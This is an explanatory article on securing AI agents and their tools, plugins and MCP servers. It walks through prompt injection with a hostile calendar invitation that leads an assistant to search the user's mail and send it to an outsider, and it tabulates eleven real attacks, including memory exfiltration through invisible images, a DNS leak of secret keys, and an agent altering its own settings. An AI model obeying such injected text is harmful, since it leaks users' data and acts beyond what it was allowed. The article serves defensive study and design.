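# Separating language models from the tools, plugins and systems around them as a security principle

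## How a language model is connected to tools, and the security terms needed

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. By itself it can draft an email but cannot send one. Developers therefore connect models to other software, such as mail servers, calendars, databases and command lines, to build systems that carry out tasks for users. Each connection is also a security risk, because an outsider who can influence the model's output may be able to influence what the connected software does.

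Engineers who follow the principle of separating a language model from the systems around it assume that the model may make mistakes or come under an attacker's influence. They therefore use ordinary software outside the model to decide which actions go ahead. Most of the security terms used here come from research on shared computers that began around 1970.

A *tool* is a function outside the model that the model can request, such as sending an email or running code. The *harness* is the ordinary software that builds the model's input, receives its requests and carries them out. An *agent* is a model together with the software that lets it call tools repeatedly until a task is complete.

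### The agent loop

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to her boss. The assistant has one tool that reads her calendar, one that searches her mail and one that sends mail. It then works in a loop.

1. The harness assembles the *context*, which is all the text the model receives at one step. At the start it holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and a description of each tool with its parameters.
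2. The model returns text. This is either a reply for the user or a request for a tool call in a fixed format. Here it is a request to read the calendar, with today's date as the argument.
3. The harness parses the request and decides whether to run it. If it does, it adds the result, the day's calendar entries, to the context.
4. The harness sends the longer context back to the model, which now returns a request to send an email, with the boss's address and a summary of the day as arguments.
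5. The harness sends the email, adds the confirmation to the context and queries the model once more. This time the output is a plain reply to the user, and the loop ends.

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes a simple way to connect a language model to a search tool. The developer tells the model to output a line in a special syntax whenever it needs a search. A short program scans the output for that syntax, runs the search and puts the results into the next prompt. Willison's own implementation took a few dozen lines of Python. Many models now have their own tool-calling format, but the model still writes the request and a separate program runs the tool.

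In that division the model executes nothing. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, make the point exact by writing the model and the tools as two kinds of function. In words, their definitions are:

- model: (messages, tool definitions) → a tool request, or a reply
- tool: (data store, arguments) → (changed data store, result)

The data store represents everything outside the conversation that a tool can read or change, such as the mailbox and the calendar. It is part of the definition of a tool but not of the model. The model outputs text, and the mailbox does not change until the harness passes that text to a tool. According to Costa and colleagues, the application is responsible for running a requested call or declining to run it.

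A developer can put a check between the model's request for a tool call and the call's execution. Many simple agents have no such check. Costa and colleagues define the *planner* as the part of an agent that decides which tool to call next, and their basic planner makes every call the model requests.

The harness keeps the conversation as a list of messages, each with a role: *system* for the developer's instructions, *user* for the user's messages, *assistant* for the model's own output, and *tool* for results. Before each query, it joins all the messages into a single string. This matters for security because the developer's instructions, the user's requests and the calendar's results all reach the model through the same channel.

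### APIs, plugins and the Model Context Protocol

An *API* (application programming interface) is the set of requests that one program accepts from another. Many tools do little more than pass requests to an API. The mail tool in the example takes the recipient, subject and body from the model's output and turns them into the request that the mail provider's API expects, using the user's credentials.

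A *plugin* is a third-party package that adds tools, and usually instructions, to an agent. Vendors also call plugins apps, skills or extensions. Installing one brings in code that the agent can trigger and text that the model will read.

The *Model Context Protocol*, or MCP, is an open standard for these connections. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, calls it the de facto integration layer for agents. The project's own announcement of its July 2026 version, by Model Context Protocol (2026), put downloads of the main development kits at close to half a billion a month. The specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), gives out three roles:

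- The *host* is the application that the user runs. It contains the harness, keeps the conversation, obtains the user's consent and enforces security policy.
- A *client* is a connector inside the host. The host creates one for each server, and a client talks to that server only.
- A *server* offers tools and data. It can be a process on the user's machine or a service on the internet.

In the example, the assistant would be the host, with one client for a calendar server and another for a mail server. The host requests a list of tools from each server. As Padilla explains, each entry has a name, a free-text description and a schema for the arguments, and the model reads the description when choosing which tool to call. A server's author therefore adds text to the context before any tool has run. Servers can also supply ready-made prompts, which go into the context verbatim. In earlier versions,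 a server could also request a completion from the model through the host, a feature called *sampling*. The July 2026 version deprecates sampling, though it will keep working for at least a year.

That version also dropped the opening handshake, so each request is now independent and includes its protocol version and capabilities. Over HTTP, the headers contain the method and the tool's name, so a gateway between client and server can authorise a call without reading the message body. The arguments are still in the body, so a gateway that reads only headers could detect a call to send an email but could not identify the recipient.

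Under one of the protocol's design rules, servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or "see into" other servers. This limits what servers receive more than what they send. The host gathers results from all the servers into one model's context, where text from the calendar server can influence a call to the mail server. The specification makes the host responsible for enforcing the rule, but how well a given host enforces it depends on its developers.

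### Prompt injection

*Prompt injection* is an attack in which text that the model processes as data makes it follow the attacker's instructions. In *direct* prompt injection, the attacker submits this text to the application themselves, for example by giving a public translation service a passage that contains instructions for the model. In *indirect* prompt injection, as Costa and colleagues define it, the attacker embeds instructions in material, such as a website or document, that the agent later processes on behalf of someone else. The indirect kind is more serious for an agent with tools, because the attacker can misuse the victim's permissions.

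An attacker can use an ordinary sentence to lead the model to output a harmful tool call itself. The attacker does not need to imitate the tool-call format, and Willison notes that developers can easily filter out commands written that way.

In the schedule example, an outsider has sent the user an invitation to a meeting today, which is on her calendar although she has never opened it. The description field contains instructions for any assistant that reads it to search her mailbox for confidential material and email the findings to the outsider. At step 3 of the loop, the harness adds the day's calendar entries to the context, including this one. At step 4, the model may request a search of her mail and then request an email sending the results to the outsider. It may also request the email to her boss that she asked for, which would leave her no reason to look further. All of these calls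 are well formed and use tools that she connected.

A less noticeable variant of the attack changes the message but not the recipient. The calendar text makes the model misreport the day's schedule, for example by giving the wrong time for a meeting, and the correct tool sends the false schedule to the correct person.

Writers differ on which inputs an attacker can control. Costa and colleagues trust the user's messages, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions, and assume the adversary can tamper only with data that tools fetch from untrusted sources. Padilla counts tool descriptions among the dangers, because whoever writes a malicious server also writes its descriptions. Costa and colleagues' assumption suits a company that builds all its own tools, but it is harder to defend once users install third-party plugins. Harm can also occur without an attacker. Costa and colleagues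 point out that a model can misread a user's intention even when nobody has tampered with the data, and it may then send an email to the wrong person.

### Older ideas from computer security

Operating-system designers met a related problem when people began to share computers. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted users with different security clearances to work on one machine at the same time. Until then, it had mostly protected its systems by keeping outsiders out and giving all users the same clearance. In *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, Anderson (1972) reported for an expert panel that sharing created a new threat from malicious users, who are already inside the system and can run their own programs. The panel found that existing systems could not withstand such users because their designers had built the controls to contain accidents. It saw little chance of adding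 security to a finished system. It also had little faith in hiring teams of testers to break in, because a team's failure does not show whether the system is secure.

Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles that engineers still cite. Its first part, *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, lists eight, two of which matter most here.

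**Least privilege** means that every program and user should operate with the smallest set of permissions the job requires. In the text's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but cannot print the full passenger list, which only the boarding agent needs. The principle limits the damage from a mistake. If someone misuses a permission, it also means investigators need to examine only the few programs that held it. For this task, the schedule assistant needs to read one day of a calendar and send one email, but does not need to search the mailbox.

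**Complete mediation** means that the system checks that every access to every object is authorized. Saltzer and Schroeder are wary of reusing the result of an earlier check. If an owner revokes a colleague's access while the colleague has the file open, a system that checked only when the file was opened will let the colleague keep reading. They also conclude that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. This is awkward for agents because a harness can identify the model as the source of a request, but the request alone does not show whether the user's sentence or the outsider's calendar entry gave rise to it.

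A **reference monitor** is a component that checks every security-relevant request against a policy, and no request can bypass it. The idea goes back to Anderson's panel. On an Android phone, for example, an app that tries to open another app's private files has to go through the operating system, which refuses.

The **trusted computing base** is everything that must work correctly for the whole system to be secure. On the phone, it includes the operating system but not the apps. A flaw in a game endangers only what the game can reach, while a flaw in the operating system endangers everything. "Trusted" means that the rest of the system depends on a component, whether or not the component deserves trust. For this reason, designers try to keep the base small, and Saltzer and Schroeder ask for protection mechanisms simple enough to inspect line by line.

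**Privilege separation** divides a program so that the part exposed to untrusted input holds few or no permissions. The standard example is OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers. It used to handle each connection with the powers of the superuser, the account that can do anything on a Unix machine, so a bug in the code that handled network data could give an attacker control of the machine. *Preventing Privilege Escalation* (Provos, Friedl and Honeyman, 2003) describes splitting OpenSSH into two processes. A child process handles all network traffic, and before login it has no privileges and can see only an empty directory. It must request any privileged operation from a second process, the monitor, which checks the request against a short list of what is permitted at that stage and shuts down if the request is invalid. For example, the child can request a signature made with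 the computer's private key, but it never receives the key itself.

Splitting OpenSSH left about two thirds of its code, including libraries, running without special privilege, and slowed logins by less than a hundredth of a second. Provos and colleagues infer that two thirds of future bugs would give an attacker no extra privilege. They call this a rough estimate because it assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. Past bugs are stronger evidence. One was in a compression library that OpenSSH used, so an audit of OpenSSH's own source could not have found it, but the split would have contained that bug too.

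After login the child takes on the privileges of the user, because the user has work to do. An attacker who seizes it at that point does not get the superuser's powers but does get everything the user may do. An email assistant is usually in that second position from the start. (Saltzer and Schroeder's similar-sounding "separation of privilege" is a different idea, a lock that needs two keys, like a bank's safe-deposit box.)

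The last of the older ideas is the **confused deputy**, a program tricked into using its legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes how the term arose at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler let users name a file to receive debugging output. The staff had also given the compiler permission to write usage statistics to a system directory, which also held the billing records. When a user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

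Hardy considers the obvious repairs and finds fault with each. The compiler could refuse file names in the system directory, but some users had a right to write there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but the directory held other sensitive files. In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, the user who ran it and the licence, and could not specify which one applied to a given file. His remedy was the *capability*, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as an unforgeable ticket that proves the right to an object. The user would give the compiler a ticket for her output file instead of a name, and she could only give it tickets she held.

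Willison applied Hardy's term "confused deputy" to prompt injection in 2023, and it fits closely. The assistant holds the user's authority to send mail, and the calendar entry supplies the destination. Hardy says the compiler's code was correct when it was written and became wrong on the day the compiler received its licence. His point also applies to assistants. A hostile calendar entry can trick an assistant that only summarises calendars into writing a bad summary, but if the assistant also has a mail tool, the entry can trick it into sending the user's mail to an attacker.

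### The model as an untrusted component

Before applying these ideas to *agent* software, designers must decide whether the model belongs inside the trusted computing base. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and five other organisations, places it outside. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats a program it runs, and enforce security in the system around it.

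"Untrusted" means that the paper's security argument assumes nothing about the model's behaviour or its resistance to manipulation. It does not imply that the model is hostile or badly made. The protection is supposed to hold whether a forbidden request comes from an attacker's text, an honest mistake or a flaw in training. A more robust model reduces how much the other defences have to stop, but security must not depend on it alone.

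For the schedule assistant, the untrusted side includes the model, the calendar entries, and the tools and their outputs, except for any part of a tool that helps enforce the policy. The trusted side consists of the operating system, any sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and system functions a program can reach), the policy, and the reference monitor. The reference monitor may be split across several checkpoints, as long as together they intercept every action before it happens. The user, an administrator or the developer writes the policy, and nothing in a calendar entry can expand what it allows. If the model's output requests an email to the outsider and the harness blocks it, no security violation has occurred by the paper's definition, even though the injection worked.

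## How tools, plugins and APIs widen the attack surface

A system's *attack surface* is the set of points where an attacker can put something in or get something out. A language model with no tools has a small attack surface. The user types text, the model returns text, and a bad reply does no harm until someone believes it or acts on it. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues that filtering the input and output is enough for such a model. An agent takes in text from many more places and sends its output to many places besides the user's screen.

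In the schedule example, the outsider's text came in through the calendar, and the mail tool could send the findings out. A chatbot with no calendar or mail tool would have had neither route.

### Routes in

A tool's description is in the model's context before the tool is used, so whoever wrote a third-party tool's description becomes a source of instructions, alongside the model's developer and user. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, point out that this text can bias the model's choices before any tool has returned a result. Even a description with no hidden command can make one tool look more suitable than another, and so affect which company receives the user's data.

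Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner (2023), in *LLM Platform Security*, found a plugin in OpenAI's ChatGPT plugin store whose description contained instructions that took over the user's session with the model. Other plugins could capture requests meant for a competitor, or every request on a given topic. Each plugin also had separate descriptions for users and for the model, so a developer could give them different accounts of what the plugin did.

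Tool results are a wider route for attacks because strangers write much of what an agent reads. A model without tools sees a stranger's web page only if the user pastes it in, which gives the user a chance to read it first, whereas an agent fetches the page itself. Early work on prompt injection mostly concerned users who typed hostile instructions themselves. *Not What You've Signed Up For* (Greshake et al., 2023) gave the first account of indirect prompt injection, in which the instructions are hidden in content the model retrieves. Its tests used controlled targets, as Padilla notes, so they showed that the attack was possible but not how many deployed systems were vulnerable to it.

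Researchers have since found versions that a search for suspicious sentences would miss. Jing and colleagues describe attacks that put the instructions in an image, or that mislead an agent through the appearance of a web page. In *retrieval poisoning*, the attacker plants false passages in a collection of documents that the agent searches. These passages may contain no instructions, and the model is misled because it reasons correctly from false evidence.

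Memory makes these attacks last longer. Without stored memory, injected text stops having any effect when the conversation ends. But many assistants save notes about the user, and the harness adds them to the context of later conversations. Chu describes an agent that retrieves a document during a routine web search, and the document corrupts its memory. The effect appears weeks later in an unrelated session, and nothing looks unusual at either point. MINJA, an attack in Chu's survey, plants false memories through queries alone. Its reported success rate of 98.2% is for getting the entries into memory, which is only the first step in doing harm with them.

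Chu's survey covers 116 papers up to April 2026, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that persist across sessions. A developer who claimed to have solved memory poisoning therefore had no common test to support the claim. Chu classified the papers alone, but classification errors are less likely to hide a whole kind of benchmark than to skew the survey's finer counts.

Updates also create a risk, because a plugin's author can change its code or descriptions after the user has approved and installed it. Security researchers call it a *rug pull* when a tool server changes what its tools do after the user has consented. Someone who uses a model without plugins is exposed only to changes made by the model's developer. The problem is older than language models. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 90,000 skills for Amazon's Alexa voice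 assistant, which found that developers could change a skill's back end after it had passed review.

Developers commonly respond by *pinning* a plugin to one exact version. In *Plugin4Shell*, Constantin (September 2026) reported a flaw in four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI) that let the owner of a plugin's repository swap a pinned version for malicious code without the user clicking anything.

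An attacker can also publish a package that is malicious from the start. In November 2026, *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported one such extension in the marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor. The extension gathered information about the computer it was running on and tried to open a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection made from inside a machine that gives an outsider access to it. This kind of attack does not depend on fooling the model, because hostile code can act on its own.

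### Routes out

Every tool call sends its arguments to whoever operates the tool. With a plain chatbot, only the company that runs the model receives the user's conversation, but a third-party tool adds another recipient. Iqbal and colleagues explain that a ChatGPT plugin's specification could request the user's entire query when a few keywords would have been enough. The model could also add details the user had not typed, such as their country. The researchers tested PDF Exporter, a plugin that turned conversations into PDF files, and saw it receive login credentials from the conversation. Its privacy policy stated that it did not collect, store or share personal information. The plugin needed the conversation to do its job, so it received the credentials without any attack.

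Links and images can also leak data, though less obviously. Most chat interfaces display formatted text, and to display an image the interface must request it from a server. The image's address can contain data, so a model under an attacker's influence can send information out by writing a reply. A link leaks data only if the user clicks it, but an image may load without any action from the user, and it can be invisible. The display is part of the software around the model and makes network requests, though a developer might not think of it as a tool. Showing the same reply as plain text would prevent the leak.

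A model by itself has no network access, but an agent that browses the web or runs commands can make requests from the machine it runs on, which may be inside a company's firewall. Tool servers can do the same. Padilla found a document-processing server that would fetch any web address it received, including that of an internal service that holds credentials for cloud machines. Padilla did not retrieve the credentials but inferred that the server could reach the service because the request took 11.9 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for a request to an unreachable address. The server's maintainer then restricted it to a list of approved domains.

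The last route out is text that another program will interpret as code. A *shell* is a program that runs typed commands, and a database accepts queries in its own language. When a harness or tool server passes the model's text to either of them, the text can trigger an action. In another of Padilla's cases, a server that searched a collection of documents inserted the search text directly into a database query, so whoever supplied the text could change what the query did. This mistake, called *SQL injection*, is much older than language models. Agents make it more dangerous because an attacker may have influenced the text. Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) add in *MCP-in-SoS* that an ordinary program makes a mostly fixed series of calls, whereas an agent chooses its calls and composes their arguments as it goes. A common bug in one tool can therefore affect far more than a single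 request.

### Tools that are safe alone and unsafe together

The danger comes from connecting the schedule assistant's three tools to one model, so a security team could review each tool separately and find nothing wrong.

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes how an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, is exposed to content the attacker could control, and can send data out. In the schedule assistant, the mailbox holds the private data, the invitation is the untrusted content, and the mail tool can send the data out.

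Removing any one of these stops the theft. Without the mail tool or another way to send data out, the outsider would never receive the mailbox's contents. If strangers could not add calendar entries or email the user, the outsider could not give the model instructions. If the assistant had no access to private data, it would have nothing worth stealing.

A single tool can supply more than one of the three. A full-featured mail tool supplies all of them, since an inbox holds private data, anyone can write to it, and the tool can send messages. A tool that fetches web pages brings in untrusted content and makes requests to servers that an attacker may run. Users can also combine all three by accident when they install plugins from different vendors, because even a careful vendor doesn't know what else the user has connected.

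Jing and colleagues point to studies of multi-step tool use in which each call looks harmless but the whole sequence is unsafe. For example, a sales assistant may normally read customer lists and fill in web forms, but reading a list and then pasting it into a stranger's form is a data breach. Chu goes further and treats harm from combinations of authorised actions as one of the properties that distinguish agents from models on their own. A check that examines each call without a record of earlier ones can approve every step of such an attack.

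Willison's rule addresses only data theft, but an attacker may instead want to delete files or give the user a false meeting time, neither of which requires an outward channel. The rule also depends on knowing every way an agent can communicate, which is hard given the routes out described above. For example, a developer who removes the mail tool but keeps an interface that loads images from any server has not closed every outward channel.

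### Where a failure begins

Willison's combination helps a developer decide which tools not to put together. Jing and colleagues address a different problem, which is that writers on agent security tend to sort attacks by type, so failures with a common cause end up under different names. Their survey sorts them by the boundary at which separation first breaks down. It uses five:

- **User–agent:** the user's text should remain a request and should not gain the authority of the developer's instructions.
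- **Agent–tool:** tools should extend what the agent can do without taking over how it decides.
- **Agent–execution:** there should be a point between a decision and its effects at which something can check, delay or block it.
- **Agent–agent:** a message from one agent should not act as an unverified command to another.
- **System–environment:** web pages, documents, emails and stored memories should remain observations.

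Each interface in this scheme has a contract that limits how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass across it. Information crosses these boundaries all the time in a working agent, so a crossing is a violation only when it exceeds the contract. Jing and colleagues assign an attack to the earliest boundary it violates and treat everything afterwards as propagation.

Under this rule, the failure caused by the hostile invitation begins at the system–environment boundary, because the calendar tool correctly returned an entry that an outsider had written. The failure then spreads to the mail tool. If the operator of the calendar server had added the instructions, the failure would have begun at the agent–tool boundary. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a user can escape a dishonest operator by switching calendar services, but any calendar that accepts invitations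 from strangers can deliver a hostile one.

Many attacks touch several boundaries, and Jing and colleagues accept that classifying them takes judgement. They find that benchmarks for attacks through the user's text and through outside content are fairly mature, but that there is less systematic work on execution, communication between agents, and recovery after an attacker has corrupted stored state. Few tests follow an attack across several boundaries, even though serious failures often happen that way.

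### Eleven attacks on real products

The best evidence that these routes exist outside the laboratory comes from attacks that security researchers have demonstrated on products in use. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* collects eleven and compares each with five security principles. Two are least privilege and complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975. The other three need a short explanation:

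- *Tamper resistance of the trusted computing base* means that an attacker cannot alter the parts of the system that enforce its security.
- *Secure information flow* means that information moves only in permitted directions, so that secrets do not reach places with no right to them.
- The *human weak link* principle requires designers to allow for mistakes by users, administrators and developers.

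Claude Code, Devin, Amp and Cursor, which appear in the table below, help programmers write code. Operator was an OpenAI agent that used a web browser for the user. The table's last column is based on the paper's summary table.

| Target | What entered | What resulted | Principles violated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT memory ("SpAIware") | Instructions in a document or website | Later conversations went to the attacker | Tamper resistance, information flow |
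| Claude Code | Instructions in a code file | Secret keys left the developer's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | A message with hidden instructions | Private data left inside a link the user clicked | Least privilege, complete mediation, information flow |
| Devin (exposed ports) | Instructions on a website | The agent's files became reachable from the internet | Least privilege, information flow |
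| Devin (secrets) | Instructions on a site such as GitHub | Stored secrets went to the attacker's server | Least privilege, information flow |
| Amp | Injected instructions | The agent changed its own settings, and unauthorised code ran | Tamper resistance, information flow |
| DeepSeek | An uploaded text file | The attacker took over the user's account | Complete mediation, information flow |
| Command-line tools ("Terminal DiLLMa") | An injected prompt | Control codes in the output hijacked the terminal | Complete mediation, information flow |
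| ChatGPT Operator | A GitHub issue | Personal details from a logged-in website reached the attacker | Information flow, human weak link |
| Cursor ("AgentFlayer") | A ticket in Jira, an issue tracker | Credentials leaked from the developer's machine | Least privilege, information flow |
| Computer-use agents ("AI ClickFix") | Instructions on a web page | The agent ran the attacker's commands | Least privilege, information flow, human weak link |

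The attack on ChatGPT's memory combined two of the routes described above. The Memories feature in the ChatGPT app for Mac was supposed to hold the user's own preferences, but nothing prevented text from an outside document or website from getting into it. Once the attacker's instructions were stored there, closing the original web page did not help, and the app kept sending the user's subsequent conversations to the attacker's server through the address of an invisible image. The app lacked both a boundary to keep outside content from writing to trusted memory and a limit on which servers it could contact.

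Claude Code asked the developer for approval before running many of the shell commands that could send data to unknown domains, but it did not ask about one network command that seemed harmless. Before that command contacts a computer, it looks up the computer's name in DNS, the internet's directory system, and the lookup can carry information. Instructions hidden in a code file led the agent to read secret keys and leak them through these lookups. Whoever compiled the list of safe commands had judged this one by its main purpose and overlooked the lookup.

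The Cursor attack worked only if the developer had turned off confirmation for the Jira tools or had switched on a mode in which Cursor runs most actions without asking. People choose such modes because constant approval requests are tiresome. For Operator, the researchers advise against asking users to confirm every page the agent visits, since they may lack the expertise or patience to judge each one.

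According to the paper's summary table, all eleven attacks violate secure information flow, six violate least privilege, three violate complete mediation, and two violate each of the remaining principles, tamper resistance and the human weak link. These counts are approximate because the paper's text differs from the table on three attacks. The text adds a violation of least privilege for the ChatGPT memory attack, adds violations of complete mediation and tamper resistance for Cursor, and omits the human weak link for Operator.

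Secure information flow covers every case, so it does little to distinguish between them. The paper introduces it mainly as a rule against leaking secrets, but in the exposed-ports case the stated violation is that Devin accepted instructions from an unknown source. The category therefore includes hostile text coming in as well as private data going out, and almost any successful prompt injection involves at least one of these.

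Ten of the eleven cases come from Embrace the Red, a single security researcher's blog that is also listed among the paper's affiliations. The cases show that many well-known products had such flaws in 2024 and 2025, but not how common the flaws are or which kind occurs most often. They also do not prove that the principles would have been easy to apply. The researchers suggest defences for nine of the eleven attacks but concede that several of these defences run into unsolved problems. For instance, limiting which files the agent could access might have protected the Cursor user, but the files an agent legitimately needs vary with the task.

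### Surveys of plugins, servers and skills

Researchers have tried to measure how widespread such problems are by examining whole collections of plugins. The earliest large attempt covered ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023 and has since replaced. Iqbal and colleagues collected the 268 plugins in the store on 6 June 2023, along with a few later ones. They checked each plugin's description, interface specification and privacy policy against a list of possible attacks, which they revised as they learned more. When a plugin looked capable of an attack, they installed and tested it.

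They counted 35 plugins that could harvest user data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account with another service, and six that could take control of the session with the model. Two plugins for managing servers gave a third party a way to log in to the user's machine. One asked for the user's password or private key, and the other asked the user to add the plugin's key to their list of authorised keys. Two other plugins each appeared in the store twice, with identical code under different developers' names, so a user could not easily tell which was genuine.

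These figures describe what plugins could do. Iqbal and colleagues stress that much of this could come from bugs, poor practice or the platform's design, and they did not accuse the developers of malice. They reported their findings to OpenAI, which replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to the platform. The researchers disagreed because they thought the issues also put users and plugins at risk. At least one plugin's developer had also reported a problem that only OpenAI could fix, and OpenAI had not fixed it.

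MCP servers are harder to survey because no single store lists them all. In July 2026 Padilla gathered possible addresses from eleven sources, including package registries, certificate records and internet-scanning services, and attempted the protocol's opening exchange with each. Four rounds over ten days confirmed 640 distinct public servers. Padilla ran automated tests on 414 of them, checked the high-confidence findings by hand and found 68 vulnerabilities serious enough to report to the maintainers. At the time of writing, 19 were public and the other 49 were under embargo to give maintainers time to respond, so outsiders could not yet check them.

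Of the 414 servers tested, 380 (91.8%) lacked OAuth, a standard way for a user to grant one program limited access to another. Some of these servers required an API key or a fixed token instead, but Padilla often found tokens that were empty or easy to guess. In the one round that recorded whether servers required a credential, 106 of 464 (23%) let anyone call tools without one. Across the 640 servers, Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared to run shell commands and required no authentication.

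The true share of public servers without OAuth could be well below 91.8%, because Padilla excluded servers that answered the first probe with an authentication error. Servers that required authentication from the start therefore had little chance of being among the 414. However, Padilla cites an earlier scan of 7,973 live servers by Zhou and colleagues that also found a majority without OAuth.

Padilla attributes the weak protection to the protocol's history. Its designers first had in mind servers that run on the user's own machine, where the operating system keeps other people out. Support for internet servers came later, and the specification left OAuth optional. A developer who follows the easiest set-up instructions gets a server with no authentication, and a hosting service can put it online within minutes. Early versions of the database programs Redis and Elasticsearch caused a similar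 problem for their owners by accepting connections from anyone by default.

A sample of public servers can show what an attacker with an internet connection is able to reach. It cannot describe the servers that people run on their own computers, which may be the majority. Nor does Padilla's count reflect use, so an abandoned experiment has the same weight as a server with thousands of users. Many servers in the sample did not last long. Of the 464 that Padilla confirmed on 21 July, 193 (41.6%) were gone three days later. The dangerous ones were more durable: only nine of the 41 with a "critical" rating had disappeared. The study also left out hostile documents that trick an agent into misusing a sound server, which is the attack that most concerns users of agents. (Whether a server can tell on whose behalf a call has been made is another problem again.)

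Kumar and colleagues instead ran automated analysis tools on the source code of 222 public repositories of MCP servers written in Python, and found at least one recognised type of weakness in 191 of them (86.0%). This method can find flaws that a test from outside would miss, and it includes servers that never go online. However, it also counts code that may never run, and a "weakness" here means a mistake that an attacker could exploit under the right conditions. Padilla confirmed far fewer problems per server, as expected, because each finding had to be confirmed by a test against a running system and a manual check. The two studies are good evidence that careless programming is common in MCP servers, but they do not measure how often it harms agents.

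*Skills* are the newest kind of plugin to attract this attention. A skill is a document that tells an agent how to do a task, sometimes bundled with scripts or reference files. When the model selects a skill as relevant, the agent loads the whole document into its context. Koc and colleagues compared the results of three automated scanners on 67,453 skills from ClawHub, the public registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw, as it stood on 31 May 2026. The first scanner, VirusTotal, combines about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services. The second, a static analyser, looks for dangerous patterns in code and text. The third, SkillSpector from the chip maker NVIDIA, uses a language model among other methods to assess what a skill's instructions would lead an agent to do.

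The three scanners seldom flagged the same skills. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one. All three flagged 468 skills, or 0.69% of the registry. For any two scanners, the skills that both flagged made up at most 10.4% of those that either flagged.

Much of the disagreement arises because the scanners look for different things. Only about a tenth of the skills included code files, so an antivirus engine had little to inspect in the rest. SkillSpector's warnings often concern how much authority a skill would have, and a legitimate skill for managing servers needs a lot. The registry, ClawHub, labelled 206 skills malicious in its final verdicts. VirusTotal had flagged 150 of these (72.8%) and SkillSpector 14 (6.8%). But SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that ClawHub labelled only suspicious. Koc and colleagues conclude that a registry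 should not rely on any one scanner to decide what to allow.

These results do not establish how many skills are malicious. A language model issued the registry's verdicts based partly on the three scanners' results, so the verdicts are not an independent test of the scanners. The researchers work for the foundation behind OpenClaw and for NVIDIA, which makes one of the scanners, and they describe their labels as provisional until people have reviewed a sample. An earlier audit by the security firm Koi Research found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 on ClawHub, about 12%, compared with 0.3% in the May snapshot. Removals and the registry's rapid growth may explain part of the gap, but the two counts also use different definitions of "malicious".

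## Why the security boundary is placed outside the model

If a model could always tell its user's instructions from an outsider's, the schedule assistant would ignore the hostile invitation, and prompt injection would be no reason to limit its tools. The argument against relying on this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Instructions and data reach the model as a single stream of text.
2. Training and markers make the model likely to keep them apart, but do not guarantee it.
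3. An attacker can try many times and may need only one success.
4. Permission for an action should therefore not depend on the model's judgement.

The main disagreement is over how much the missing guarantee matters, since attacks on the best models now rarely succeed in some tests.

### One stream of tokens

A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and repeatedly calculates which token is likely to come next. The harness adds markers between messages to show who wrote each one, and developers often add more around text from outside. These markers are also tokens. In training, the model learns to treat a tool result differently from a user's message, but this is only a tendency. The calendar entry and the user's request still go through the same calculation, and either can affect which tool the model requests.

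Training can make the model very unlikely to act on an instruction in a calendar entry, but nobody can rule out that some entry will make it do so. The same input can also produce different outputs on different runs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that even if a developer removes that randomness, an attacker can look for a change in the input that leads to a forbidden action.

Security engineers often compare prompt injection to SQL injection, an old database flaw that programmers can prevent with a *prepared statement*. The program first sends the database a query with a placeholder, such as a request for all orders by a customer whose name will follow. The database parses the query before filling in the name, so it treats any commands in the name as plain text.

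Processors offer a similar protection. In one old type of attack, an intruder sent a program more data than it had room for and got the processor to run part of that data as code. Operating systems can now mark a region of memory as writable or executable but not both, so the processor does not run anything that arrived as data. Attackers partly got around this by stringing together pieces of code already in memory, but they can no longer simply supply their own.

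Both protections work even for inputs nobody has anticipated, and neither has an equivalent inside a language model. A query language's grammar determines which parts of a query are commands. In ordinary language, "please reply by Friday" may be a fact to report or an instruction to follow, depending on what the user wants. Researchers are still looking for a precise definition of the separation they want a model to maintain.

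Users also want agents to follow some of the instructions they find. Someone who asks an agent to connect two programs expects it to read and follow the documentation, whereas a database never needs to run a customer's name as a command. Even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not stop false information, such as a wrong meeting time, because it contains no instruction.

David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in the centre's December 2025 post *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because it leads developers to expect a complete fix. David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Hardy could repair the confused compiler with capabilities, but David C sees no such repair for a language model, so developers can only reduce the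 likelihood and impact of an attack. They should rely mainly on safeguards that limit what the system can do and contain no language model. If an application cannot tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

The post also cites the history of SQL injection as a reason for urgency. These attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were already a core part of many websites but few sites had protected themselves. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of attacks if companies build language models into most of their applications without planning for prompt injection.

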